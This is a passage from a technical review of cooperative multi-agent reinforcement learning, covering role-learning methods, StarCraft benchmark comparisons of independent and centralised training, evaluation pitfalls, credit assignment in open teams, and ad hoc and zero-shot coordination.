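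Another compromise, used in Kaleidoscope, is to give each agent a learned mask over a common network, much as the lifelong learners had a mask for each task. Kaleidoscope scored about as well as HyperMARL on four simulated robots. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) decompose the shared network's weights into common directions and let each agent learn how strongly to use each one. They report competitive scores with fewer resources than earlier methods of this kind.

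### Three early ways to learn roles

A label identifies an agent, but the network must still learn what that agent should do. Around 2020, researchers tried to make roles an explicit part of learning.

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents a role as three numbers. A role encoder takes an agent's current observation and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent's role ρ is drawn. A role decoder, which is a hypernetwork, turns ρ into weights for the agent's value network. QMIX then combines the agents' values as usual. Because the role depends on the observation, it can change during an episode.

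Nothing so far makes these numbers meaningful, so ROMA adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_TD + 0.0001 L_I + 0.01 L_D

L_TD is the usual Q-learning error. L_I makes roles identifiable. Another network guesses the role from the agent's past behaviour τ as well as its observation o, and L_I measures the distance between the guess q(ρ|τ, o) and the encoder's distribution p(ρ|o). This discourages roles from changing at every step for no reason. L_D encourages specialisation by pushing every pair of agents i and j towards

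I(ρᵢ; τⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > U

I measures how much agent j's behaviour reveals about agent i's role, d is a learned measure of how much their behaviour differs, and U is a threshold. The loss also keeps the d values small overall. A pair of agents can therefore meet the condition by having similar roles, but must otherwise behave differently.

ROMA outperformed QMIX and several other methods on the StarCraft maps that Wang and colleagues tested. On a map with three types of unit, the average learned difference d was 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. Without the specialisation and identifiability terms, the team never won on this map. The specialisation term contributed more. On a map with ten identical marines, roles changed during the battle, and the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire away from the injured.

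*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a role as a subset of actions. The method first learns a description of each action by predicting the next observation and the reward, then groups actions with similar effects into roles. On a map with 24 identical enemies, the descriptions of an agent's 30 actions fell into three clusters: attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. A role selector gives each agent a role every few steps, and the agent considers only that role's actions until the next choice.

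RODE had the best results on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps compared with methods including ROMA and QMIX, although it usually learned more slowly on the easy maps. Versions of RODE that used random subsets of actions, or kept the two-level structure but allowed all actions, did no better than QMIX. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting each role to a smaller set of actions with similar effects, which makes exploration easier. Limiting actions this way is different from dividing the work, because every agent can pick the same role at once.

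Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, reward agents for being recognisable. A classifier learns to guess which agent an observation came from, and agent i receives

r + α p(i|oᵢ)

where r is the team reward and p(i|oᵢ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct agent. Suppose cook A has spent slightly more time by the pot than cook B, and the classifier gives A a probability of 0.9 there. With α = 0.2, A gets a bonus of 0.18 for standing by the pot, while B would get only 0.02. Small differences therefore grow. Two further terms make the classifier more confident and its guesses more consistent over time, which helps when the agents start out nearly identical.

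In one test, four firefighters share a tank with four units of water. Agents trained with QMIX put out four nearby fires and then ran out of water. When the bonus was added to MAAC, another standard algorithm, two agents fetched water while the other two fought fires in different places. ROMA learned more slowly on this task. Jiang and Lu attribute this partly to the agents starting with identical observations, which leads the role encoder to give them similar roles.

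Jiang and Lu's method also needs agents to have different observations. If all agents observe the same thing, the classifier can't tell them apart, so the bonus wouldn't help in the one-shot game with two jobs. If the classifier's input includes the labels, it can identify the agents even when they all behave the same way. The bonus can also change which policy is best, because it rewards agents for being different even when that doesn't help the team. In the larger tasks, Jiang and Lu reduced the bonus to zero during training.

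These methods are now mainly of historical interest. ROMA did poorly in the SEAC experiments, and Tessera and colleagues left ROMA and RODE out of their comparison because they thought earlier studies showed little practical advantage from using them. All three methods did badly on a later set of tasks that really requires a division of labour.

### The Composite Task Challenge

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CTC*, point out that agents can pass most popular tests without dividing the work. In StarCraft battles, a good tactic is for all units to shoot the same enemy. In simulated football, one player can keep the ball and do most of the work. In the warehouse, one robot's extra deliveries make up for another's failures. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a method has learned roles.

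The Composite Task Challenge has four StarCraft tasks, each with two to four subtasks that start at the same time in different places. The team loses as soon as it fails any subtask. In a defence subtask, enemies advance on a building and capture it after 7 steps unless a unit blocks them. In a pursuit subtask, the team has 21 steps to destroy a retreating enemy. One task, for example, gives the team two marines, two marauders and two medivacs, which heal other units. One enemy medivac flees while the other five enemies attack a building. Both sides always have the same units, so the team loses if it sends all its units to one place.

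Li and colleagues tested nine methods, including Jiang and Lu's method, QMIX, ROMA and RODE. Every method had a win rate of zero on every task.

Game lengths show that some teams partly succeeded. In the task with the fleeing medivac, games played by RODE eventually lasted more than 60 steps, so the team must have completed the pursuit. But the agent that completed it then wandered about while its teammates lost the defence. QMIX agents did the same in another task. Both sets of agents had learned to split up but not to help elsewhere after finishing their own job.

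To check that the tasks were solvable, Li and colleagues added rewards for damaging enemy medivacs and for attacking. They also extended QMIX's shared network with several sub-networks (experts) that process different inputs differently. With both changes, the agents won some games on all four tasks, though only about 10% on one. On the task with three defence subtasks, the extra rewards alone raised the best win rate of GoMARL, a method that learns to group agents, from zero to over 80%. GoMARL could therefore represent a suitable division of labour but hadn't found it from the original reward. The extra rewards didn't help ROMA on any task, and they gave QMIX and GoMARL little or no reliable gain on the other three.

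Because every method scored zero, we also can't tell which is closest to a solution. Each method used the settings that had worked best in its original implementation, and some might have won games if tuned for these tasks. The results are strong evidence that success on the older battles doesn't carry over to tasks that require a division of labour, but weaker evidence that these methods can't learn to divide labour.

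### When a role has to change hands

The wandering agents needed a new role halfway through the game. Labels make changing roles harder, because an agent's label stays the same when its work changes. Suppose cook B always serves the soup and then has to leave. If the cooks share a network with labels, the network still contains the serving skill, and cook A could use it by switching to B's label. But something has to trigger the switch, and someone then has to take over A's old job.

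*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can change roles at the right moment. In its Pressure Plate task, a locked door separates three agents from their goal. One agent has to stand on a plate to keep the door open while the others go through. The others then hold down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow.

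One method uses a hypernetwork to make a small correction to the last layer of a shared policy. It produces a correction for each agent at the start and keeps it fixed until an event occurs, such as a door opening or an agent dropping out, when it produces new ones. The method also scales the corrections to keep the diversity of behaviour across the team at a chosen level.

Büchi and colleagues' hypernetwork was the only method tested that solved Pressure Plate. A plain shared network failed, as did HyperMARL, which fixes each agent's weights for the whole episode, and a method that generates new weights at every step. When the researchers let their hypernetwork act only at the start, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door.

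That last comparison is the most useful, because the rest of the method was unchanged. But the new corrections also act as a memory of what has happened, which the agents need because they can't tell the current phase of the task from a single observation. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with enough memory could in principle do the same. Their hypernetwork also takes every agent's observations as input during the task, so it needs communication that fully decentralised agents don't have. The designer also has to define the events beforehand.

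The updates mattered less on tasks that depend less on changing roles. Without them, the median completion rate fell from 96% to 88% in a navigation task and from 98% to 86% in Dispersion. When agents had to push a package together, the median stayed at 100%, although one of the five runs failed. HyperMARL did badly on Dispersion in this study, contrary to Tessera and colleagues' results. The two studies used different controls, training settings and measures of success, so it isn't clear how far either result depends on the set-up.

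Büchi and colleagues also removed an agent during the task, which the team had never experienced in training. In football, they removed one of the three players at a random moment. In Pressure Plate, they removed whichever agent first reached the second plate, just as it took on an essential job. The remaining agents recovered in both tasks, and their results stayed well above those of the other methods with a full team. However, Büchi and colleagues didn't remove an agent from the teams trained with the other methods, so the experiment shows that a team can survive the loss of a specialist but not how much worse a team with fixed roles would have coped.

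HyperMARL's design can't accommodate a change in the number of agents, so Büchi and colleagues had to exclude it from their tests with larger and smaller teams. Roles that depend on the situation transfer more easily to teams of a different size. In RODE, any agent can take any role, and a policy trained with six agents still won half its games on a map with three times as many agents, without further training.

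## Benchmark comparisons of independent and centralised training

Researchers tested COMA, ROMA and RODE on battles from the video game StarCraft, which became the standard test of how much a team gains from centralised training. The proofs and small games gave reason to expect a large gain, and the first results seemed to confirm it. In 2020, however, an independent version of PPO won battles that the centralised methods had almost never won.

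### The StarCraft challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 battles. Each agent controls one unit, sees other units up to a distance of 9 and can shoot up to a distance of 6. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The team is rewarded for damage to enemies, with 10 extra points for each kill and 200 for a win. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, or make enemies chase them while staying out of reach. In the Corridor battle, six units must block a narrow passage to keep 24 enemies from surrounding them.

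The table gives win rates in percent for some of the maps. The scripted rule in the last column makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy until that enemy dies.

| | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| bane vs bane | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| MMM2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
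| Average of all 14 maps | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

Value factorisation clearly outperformed independent Q-learning, in line with the theory. COMA, which has the most explicit credit assignment of the four, did slightly worse on average than the scripted rule. But COMA learns only from new episodes, while the other three also reuse old ones from a replay memory, so its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of its counterfactual baseline.

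### Independent PPO and MAPPO

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained every agent with PPO on the team reward, using a critic that saw only the agent's own observations. After 10 million steps, this method, IPPO, won 80% of battles on Corridor, 60% on 6h vs 8z and 90% on 3s5z vs 3s6z. No method in the 2019 tests had won more than 3% on any of these maps. When the critic received the full state instead, results on several hard maps got worse.

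Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps in the test, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping protects agents from some of the non-stationarity. This is plausible, because small steps also kept the two cooks on the circular path from swapping directions forever. But clipping also helps single agents in fixed environments, so the test doesn't show why it helped here.

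Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared IPPO with MAPPO, whose critic sees information about the whole team, on 23 StarCraft maps and three other benchmarks. They gave QMIX an equally large hyperparameter search. On most StarCraft maps, both PPO methods did at least as well as QMIX, and the two PPO methods were usually within a few points of each other. The gap was larger on the 27m vs 30m map, where MAPPO won 94% of battles, IPPO 70% and QMIX 39%.

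Yu and colleagues also found that reusing each batch too much hurt performance, and they recommend a clipping parameter ε below 0.2. One reason for caution is that changes in the agents' action probabilities multiply across a team. If ten agents all reach the upper clipping limit at ε = 0.2, their joint action becomes 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as probable, compared with about 1.6 times at ε = 0.05.

The central critic helped most in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also sees the player's own cards during training. These are the average scores out of 25:

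| Players | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 20.8 |

In the football scenarios, PPO beat QMIX by a wide margin, for example 88% to 8% in an attack by three players on one defender and a goalkeeper. But every player sees the full state, which makes IPPO and MAPPO the same method, so these results don't show whether a central critic helps.

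Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested a wider range of games using untuned default settings. Independent Q-learning came a close second in Pong, a competitive game, and once its network had a memory, it matched the centralised methods in a task where each of two agents knows only the other's destination. In a chase with three predators and one prey, however, independent agents learned to do well individually but not to cooperate with their allies.

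### How far the results contradict the theory

In theory, independent learners lose their convergence guarantee, but this doesn't mean that they will fail. The theoretical results are also more favourable for policy gradients than for Q-learning, because small simultaneous policy updates can improve a shared return. IPPO's success is consistent with this result, although the theorem doesn't cover neural networks or partial observability.

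Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested IPPO on a stag hunt, a game that penalises failed coordination, and found that it was prone to relative overgeneralisation, as many factorisation methods are. They conclude that the StarCraft maps probably don't pose this problem. One possible reason is that a battle lasts many steps, so agents can coordinate one after another instead of all at once.

These "independent" learners also shared their networks. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by training MAPPO with a separate actor and critic for each agent. The average win rate across ten maps fell from 95% to 64%. On MMM2, it fell from 91% to 13%, while replacing the central critic with a local one lowered it only to 87%. Separate networks each learn from one agent's data, so some of them might have caught up with more training. Still, sharing a network mattered much more on this map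 than centralising the critic. The independent Q-learners of 2019 also shared a network but never won on MMM2, so sharing wasn't enough by itself.

### Policies that saw only the time step

The maps may also have been too predictable to test coordination under uncertainty. If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, the team can memorise one good sequence of actions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (*SMACv2*, 2022) tested this by training agents that saw only their own label and the number of the current time step, though the algorithms could still use the full state during training.

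With MAPPO, such agents did as well as agents with normal observations on four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. With QMIX, they also did well on MMM2. They learned a good policy with at least one of the two algorithms on all but four of the maps: Corridor, 6h vs 8z, 3s5z vs 3s6z and 5m vs 6m.

That list includes all three maps on which IPPO had its most striking wins over QMIX, so memorised sequences don't easily explain those wins. But they do make the average over all maps a less reliable measure of coordination, because agents could do well on many of the maps without reacting to anything.

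SMACv2 randomises each side's unit types and starting positions, and gives the units more varied sight and attack ranges. Agents that saw only the time step could no longer learn a good policy on any map. Agents with normal observations won roughly half their battles when the sides had equal numbers, but very few when their 20 units faced 23. MAPPO and IPPO again scored almost the same. QMIX generally scored higher than both and learned from fewer steps, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. Each method had only three runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

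Randomness doesn't guarantee that agents need each other's information, so Ellis and colleagues added a version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it afterwards. Its teammates have to infer where that enemy is, for example from the first agent's behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these tasks when everyone could see the enemies, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent could.

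### Tuning and the choice of maps

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) kept QMIX's basic design but changed details such as the optimiser, the size of the replay memory and the length of the exploration phase. Changing the optimiser raised the win rate on Corridor from 0% to 100%. On 6h vs 8z, extending the exploration phase from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38 points, but extending it to a million caused learning to collapse.

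The next table compares their results with the earlier ones, in percent. The early MAPPO scores come from another group's benchmark, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cited for comparison.

| | Corridor | 6h vs 8z | 3s5z vs 3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, original tests | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| QMIX, tuned as much as MAPPO | 84 | 9 | 83 |
| QMIX, tuned for each map | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| IPPO, original tests | 80 | 60 | 90 |
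| IPPO, compared with MAPPO | 98 | 84 | 83 |
| MAPPO, early benchmark | 0 | 9 | 80 |
| MAPPO, later version | 100 | 88 | 84 |

The same algorithm can score 0% or 100% on Corridor, so a selective comparison of two results could make either independent or centralised training look far better. The choice of input to the central critic may explain part of MAPPO's improvement. Yu and colleagues found that the simulator's summary of the state omits useful information about each agent, such as its available actions. Combining all agents' observations into one input also worked badly on maps with many agents. MAPPO performed best when its critic received both global and agent-specific information.

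With equal tuning, much of QMIX's lead over VDN also disappeared. On the eight hard maps used in both the 2019 tests and the comparison by Hu and colleagues, QMIX's average lead fell from 19 percentage points to 4, with win rates of 94% for QMIX and 89% for VDN in the later comparison. Several newer methods relax QMIX's restriction on the team value, which is a real limitation in the climbing game, but they did no better than QMIX on these maps.

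Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022. A third of these papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Reported scores for QMIX on MMM2 differed widely, even between papers that used the same game version and training length.

They also reanalysed the original runs from 2019. QMIX beat VDN over all 14 maps, but on a selection of two easy, two medium and two hard maps there was no difference in performance, and VDN learned from fewer steps. In the published win rates, VDN averages 59% on those six maps and QMIX 58%. A study could easily have missed QMIX's overall advantage this way, since testing on only six maps would not have looked unusual.

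Map selection remains a problem. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, a 2025 paper, tests on nearly 20 maps and reports that six earlier papers each used between 4 and 11. It also uses the old map names for randomised SMACv2 battles, so its MMM2 scores and older ones come from different tasks.

### Results on newer benchmarks

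More recent benchmarks have largely reproduced the small difference between IPPO and MAPPO. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, both do well in most scenarios, and IPPO is ahead in three. QMIX also beats independent Q-learning in several scenarios, as it did in 2019. On *CAMAR* (2025), where agents must navigate around obstacles and each other, MAPPO comes first and IPPO second. Two other methods with central critics are far behind, so a central critic does not guarantee a good result.

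No general ranking of algorithms has held across tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods with top scores in StarCraft and football can do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks. Better credit assignment may still help in the randomised battles of SMACv2. The method in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) significantly outperformed MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO there, though this comparison comes from the paper that introduced the method.

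IPPO's high scores also depend on the reward for damage. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), agents received a reward only for reaching the goal, and IPPO won no battles on 3m, 2s3z or 6h vs 8z. With the usual reward, Yu and colleagues' IPPO agents had won 100% of battles on the first two maps and 84% on the third.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended the audit to 37 scenarios, including StarCraft-style battles, Overcooked, Hanabi and simulated robots. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without a memory of earlier observations. Memory reliably improved the return in only 43% of scenarios, even though an agent with a partial view should generally need its history. Memory may still help in some of the other 57%, since a limited number of runs can miss a small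 benefit. The results also cover only these two algorithms, and a better one might make more use of memory.

The gap between independent and centralised training is clearest when a team cannot succeed unless its agents help each other. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) used a grid world where agents must get past deadly lasers to reach exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let a teammate pass, but earns nothing for doing so. A logic solver checked whether the team could win each layout within a time limit without such help.

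Five algorithms were trained and then tested on new layouts. On layouts where agents could all get out without helping each other, the whole team did so in up to 79% of attempts. On layouts that required help, the whole team got out in at most 0.4% of attempts, although an average of up to 29% of agents reached an exit. Layouts that require help may also be harder in other ways, but the near-total failure matches the zero win rates on the Composite Task Challenge. Partial scores can mislead, because agents that never help anyone can still collect rewards for their own exits.

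### What a ranking reveals about the causes

IPPO and MAPPO both face non-stationarity and the credit assignment problem, so comparing them doesn't test how much either problem matters. MAPPO's critic receives more information than IPPO's, but its estimates still go out of date as teammates learn. Both methods train on the team reward and, unlike COMA, neither compares an agent's action with the alternatives. A tie between them shows that the critic's extra information made little difference on that task, but credit assignment may still be hard and teammates' learning may still do harm.

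To isolate credit assignment, Lee and colleagues changed only the reward in a two-player version of Space Invaders, where the game records who shot each alien. Independent learners did about as well with the sum of both players' rewards as with their own. But with only two players, the teammate adds little noise to the summed reward, and neither player needs the other's help to score. The same test with 20 agents would be much more informative.

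Testing the role of non-stationarity requires a different control. One could train one agent alongside teammates that keep learning and another alongside frozen copies of skilled teammates, then measure how much clipping helps in each case. If clipping helped much more when teammates were learning, that would support Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' explanation of IPPO's success. They varied the clipping in their experiments but always let the whole team learn.

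## What standard methods assume stays fixed

In most of the benchmark comparisons, a team kept the same members and the same task from the start of training to the final test. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a closed environment. In an open environment, a warehouse robot may break down, a new kind of order may arrive, or another company's robots may start working in the same building.

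### What changes, and when

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that words such as "robust" and "scalable" cover very different changes. They separate changes to the learning setting, to the deployed policy and to the test. Suppose a kitchen with two trained cooks gets a third:

- **Learning setting:** Can the algorithm train three cooks, or does it need a new design?
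- **Deployed policy:** Can the two trained cooks work with the newcomer, and how much extra training do they need?
- **Test:** Did only the number of cooks change? If the kitchen also got bigger, a lower score has two possible causes.

Hu and colleagues distinguish four levels of effort when a deployed policy faces a new situation: using it unchanged, giving it information about the situation, training it further, and training again from scratch. A policy that recovers after a million more training steps may be quick to retrain, but it couldn't handle the change without that training.

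They also judge which families of methods suit which learning settings. In the table, "individual rewards" means that agents have similar aims but each receives its own reward. Mean-field methods represent an agent's many teammates by their average behaviour.

| | Larger teams | Individual rewards | Distributed training | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value factorisation (QMIX) | no | no | no | no |
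| Counterfactual and Shapley credit (COMA) | no | no | no | no |
| Central critics (MAPPO) | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Updates in turn (HAPPO) | partly | no | partly | no |
| Mean-field methods | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independent learning | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These are judgements from the literature, not test results. A "yes" means only that a method can run in that setting, and Hu and colleagues note that independent learners often coordinate poorly. The "yes" for distributed training also assumes that the learners are separate, but the independent PPO agents that did well in StarCraft shared a network.

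### Teams that gain and lose members

A central critic that takes ten numbers from each of five agents has 50 inputs, so it has no room for a sixth agent's data. Designers can reserve empty slots or use a network that accepts any number of agents, and some language-model teams have run with more agents than they had in training. But accepting a new agent's data doesn't determine how much credit that agent deserves.

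Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, study this problem using definitions from earlier work by Eck and colleagues:

- **Agent openness:** Agents join or leave, either for good or temporarily.
- **Task openness:** Tasks appear, change or disappear.
- **Type openness:** An agent's abilities, preferences or goals change.

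Type openness is a problem for methods that tie a role to an agent's label, because the label stays the same when the agent's abilities change.

Agent openness can break the link between work and reward. Suppose cook B fills the pot but, in half of all episodes, leaves before the soup is ready. Cook A then serves it, and the team gets 20. If the algorithm stops recording rewards for B when B leaves, filling the pot appears to earn 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 10 without discounting. B would therefore prefer another job that immediately earns the team 12. A new cook who arrives just before the soup is served gets 20 for doing nothing. A central critic could correct B's estimate by predicting what the team will earn after B leaves, but only if its predictions are accurate for the new team.

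Saleh Abadi and Soh tested deep Q-learning and MAPPO on a small firefighting task. Three stationary agents face two fires on a 3 × 3 grid, and each chooses between fighting a fire and doing nothing. In the open versions, agents drop out to recharge or repair equipment, new fires start, or worn equipment reduces an agent's range and power. After 160,000 training episodes, rewards were lower in every open version than in the closed one, where none of this happens. The drop was smallest when only the agents' abilities changed and largest when all three kinds of openness were combined. Training losses also became noisier, and learning took about 1.2 times as long.

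Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute the decline to wrongly assigned credit, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. An agent that is recharging can't fight fires, so even a perfect team would score lower. New fires also make rewards less predictable, which can produce noisy losses even when every agent gets the right credit. A better test would be to train a second team in the same open task with each agent's true contribution as its reward. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a member leaves for good, because its agents come back after recharging.

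In a 2020 study, removing one agent lengthened a task by about 50%, and removing two nearly tripled its duration. The study has been cited as evidence about MAPPO, although it came out before the main MAPPO paper. Part of the slowdown must also have come from having fewer agents to do the work.

### Credit when a teammate is replaced

Agents that stay can also receive misleading signals. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two robots that have to cover two landmarks. If a slow robot replaces the fast one, the team's return drops whatever the other robot does, but it becomes more useful for that robot to help cover its partner's landmark. With invented numbers, the returns might be:

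| | Fast partner stays | Slow partner arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot stays at its own landmark** | 10 | 2 |
| **Robot helps at the other landmark** | 8 | 6 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average return is 6.5. Helping returns 0.5 less than this average after a replacement, even though it was the better choice, and 1.5 more when the fast partner stays, even though it was the worse choice.

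Thakur and Singhal's method, TOCA, splits the expected return into four parts:

Q(h, a, e) = μ(h) + q_A(h, a) + q_E(h, e) + q_AE(h, a, e)

Here h is the history, a is the agents' actions, and e is the replacement event. The parts are the overall average, the effect of the actions, the effect of the event, and the extra effect of that combination of actions and event. For helping after a replacement, the parts add up to 6.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 6. The agents learn only from the action effect, q_A, and the combination effect, q_AE, so helping gets +2 after a replacement and −1 otherwise.

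Helping averages +0.5 with either signal, so the ordinary signal is noisier but not biased. This holds only if the agents' actions don't affect who gets replaced. If a robot breaks its partner by driving into it, the loss should count against that robot, but TOCA would wrongly remove the loss.

In a simple test where the true parts were known, TOCA earned 341, while MAPPO earned 319 with or without information about replacements. Dropping q_AE reduced the return to 299. Thakur and Singhal conclude that agents need this part of the credit, but their theory doesn't predict the drop. When replacements are independent of actions, the q_AE values for each action average to zero, as +1.5 and −1.5 do for helping, so leaving them out shouldn't change the average update. Errors in the learned parts may explain the drop. A version without the constraint that keeps the parts separate earned the most,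 374, even though its estimates of the agents' credit after replacements were less accurate.

Thakur and Singhal describe a real problem, but the evidence for their solution is weak. In a navigation task with four agents, a variant that gives q_AE half weight scored −38.3 at the highest replacement rate, compared with −39.3 for MAPPO. Averaged over all rates, the difference was only 0.1, well within the margin of error. A simple greedy policy that Thakur and Singhal used to check the task scored −28.6 at the highest rate, better than any of the trained teams.

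### Changed teammates and a changed world

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, distinguish two causes of non-stationarity. If a cook's partner stops bringing onions, only the partner's policy has changed. If someone moves the pot, the transition function T has changed. Both changes look the same to the cook, because a familiar action in a familiar place now has a different result. A designer can tell them apart by freezing the partner's policy. If the results of the cook's actions still drift, T is changing.

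Saleh Abadi and Soh cite a single-agent example of external change. Changing the mass of the pole in a pole-balancing task reduced the trained agent's reward to nearly zero.

Many of the remedies for learning teammates don't help when the environment itself changes, such as when someone moves the pot in the kitchen. Small or alternating policy updates only slow down changes in the partner's behaviour. A critic that sees every agent's actions can account for a partner's new habits, but its values still describe the kitchen before the move. An optimistic learner may do worst of all, because it never lowers an estimate. If waiting at the pot's old position once earned 10 and now earns nothing, its estimate stays at 10.

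If each cook receives the pot's location as an input, one policy can handle several layouts, but that input doesn't show whether the partner will bring onions. Forgetting old data faster helps when either the layout or the partner's behaviour changes, but it makes estimates noisier.

### Agents that act at different times

A Dec-POMDP assumes that every agent picks an action at every step. In practice, one robot may be halfway through a long trip when another finishes its job. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) describes an extension with macro-actions, such as "fetch an onion", which can start and end at different times for different agents. If a macro-action lasts k steps, Q-learning can use the target

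r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q(s′, u)

where u is the next macro-action. This works for an agent that learns alone, but value factorisation needs everyone's choice at the same moment. If cook A's trip takes eight steps and cook B chooses again after three, A has no choice to make at that point, so the two cooks' values don't describe a joint decision.

*ToMacVF* (2025) extends the individual-global-max condition to macro-actions that start and end at different times. Its method did well on several asynchronous tasks and can be combined with any form of value factorisation. Hu and colleagues' "no" for value-factorisation methods therefore applies to the standard versions but not to all possible ones.

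Agents can also update at different times. Independent learners can update whenever they have new data, but HAPPO can't do this as easily, because each agent has to account for the changes that earlier agents made in the same round.

### Central information and a common goal

Collecting the whole team's data for a central critic or for value factorisation is easy in a simulator but may be impossible when robots have slow connections or belong to companies that don't share data. How much performance drops without this data depends on the task. Independent PPO nearly matched MAPPO on most StarCraft maps but scored more than two points lower in five-player Hanabi.

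Value factorisation, difference rewards and Shapley values all start from a single team reward, as do several of the convergence proofs. If one cook earns money for soups and the other for salads, there is no team reward unless someone decides how to weigh soups against salads. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) examines which goals reward the agent, which reward a teammate, and which a single agent can achieve. If a salad benefits only cook A, and A can make it alone, A shouldn't wait for help. The vast majority of work on cooperation with unfamiliar partners still assumes a common reward, so there is little evidence about mixed goals in such teams.

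### Unfamiliar teammates

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can join teammates it has never trained with. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the problem to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues. The designer usually controls only one agent, which must infer what its teammates are doing from their behaviour. A common approach is to define several types of teammate in advance and update the probability of each type during the task. This works best if the real teammates resemble one of those types. Many methods also need to see the full state or the teammates' actions at some stage, a requirement that *RecBayes* (2025) removes.

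*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) covers teams with several controlled agents and a varying number of outsiders. Its method, POAM, learns to predict what the outsiders will see and do, and its predictions improve during an episode. POAM did better with unfamiliar types of teammate than independent PPO on all the StarCraft tasks tested. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, 2025) outperformed POAM on a StarCraft task with a centralised transformer, a network that can process histories from any number of agents. The transformer needs the controlled agents to share their observations and actions, whereas POAM's agents learn independently and don't need to share them.

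In the formulation given in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these teams are open only in that their members are drawn at random at the start of each interaction. A policy that handles a new team every time could still fail if a member left halfway through.

### Conventions that clash

In zero-shot coordination, designers may agree on a training method in advance, but their agents first meet at test time. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the difficulty with this shared payoff:

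| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that train together settle on either action 1 or action 2 and score 2. If half of all teams settle on each action, an agent paired with a separately trained agent scores 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. Action 3 would have guaranteed a score of 1. Researchers call the score with training partners self-play and the score with separately trained agents cross-play.

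Other-Play, a method from 2020, discourages arbitrary choices by randomly relabelling the game for each agent during training, in ways that leave the game unchanged. In this game, it swaps actions 1 and 2 half the time. A team that always picks action 1 then scores 0 on average, so action 3 becomes the best choice. But the designer has to know the game's symmetries beforehand.

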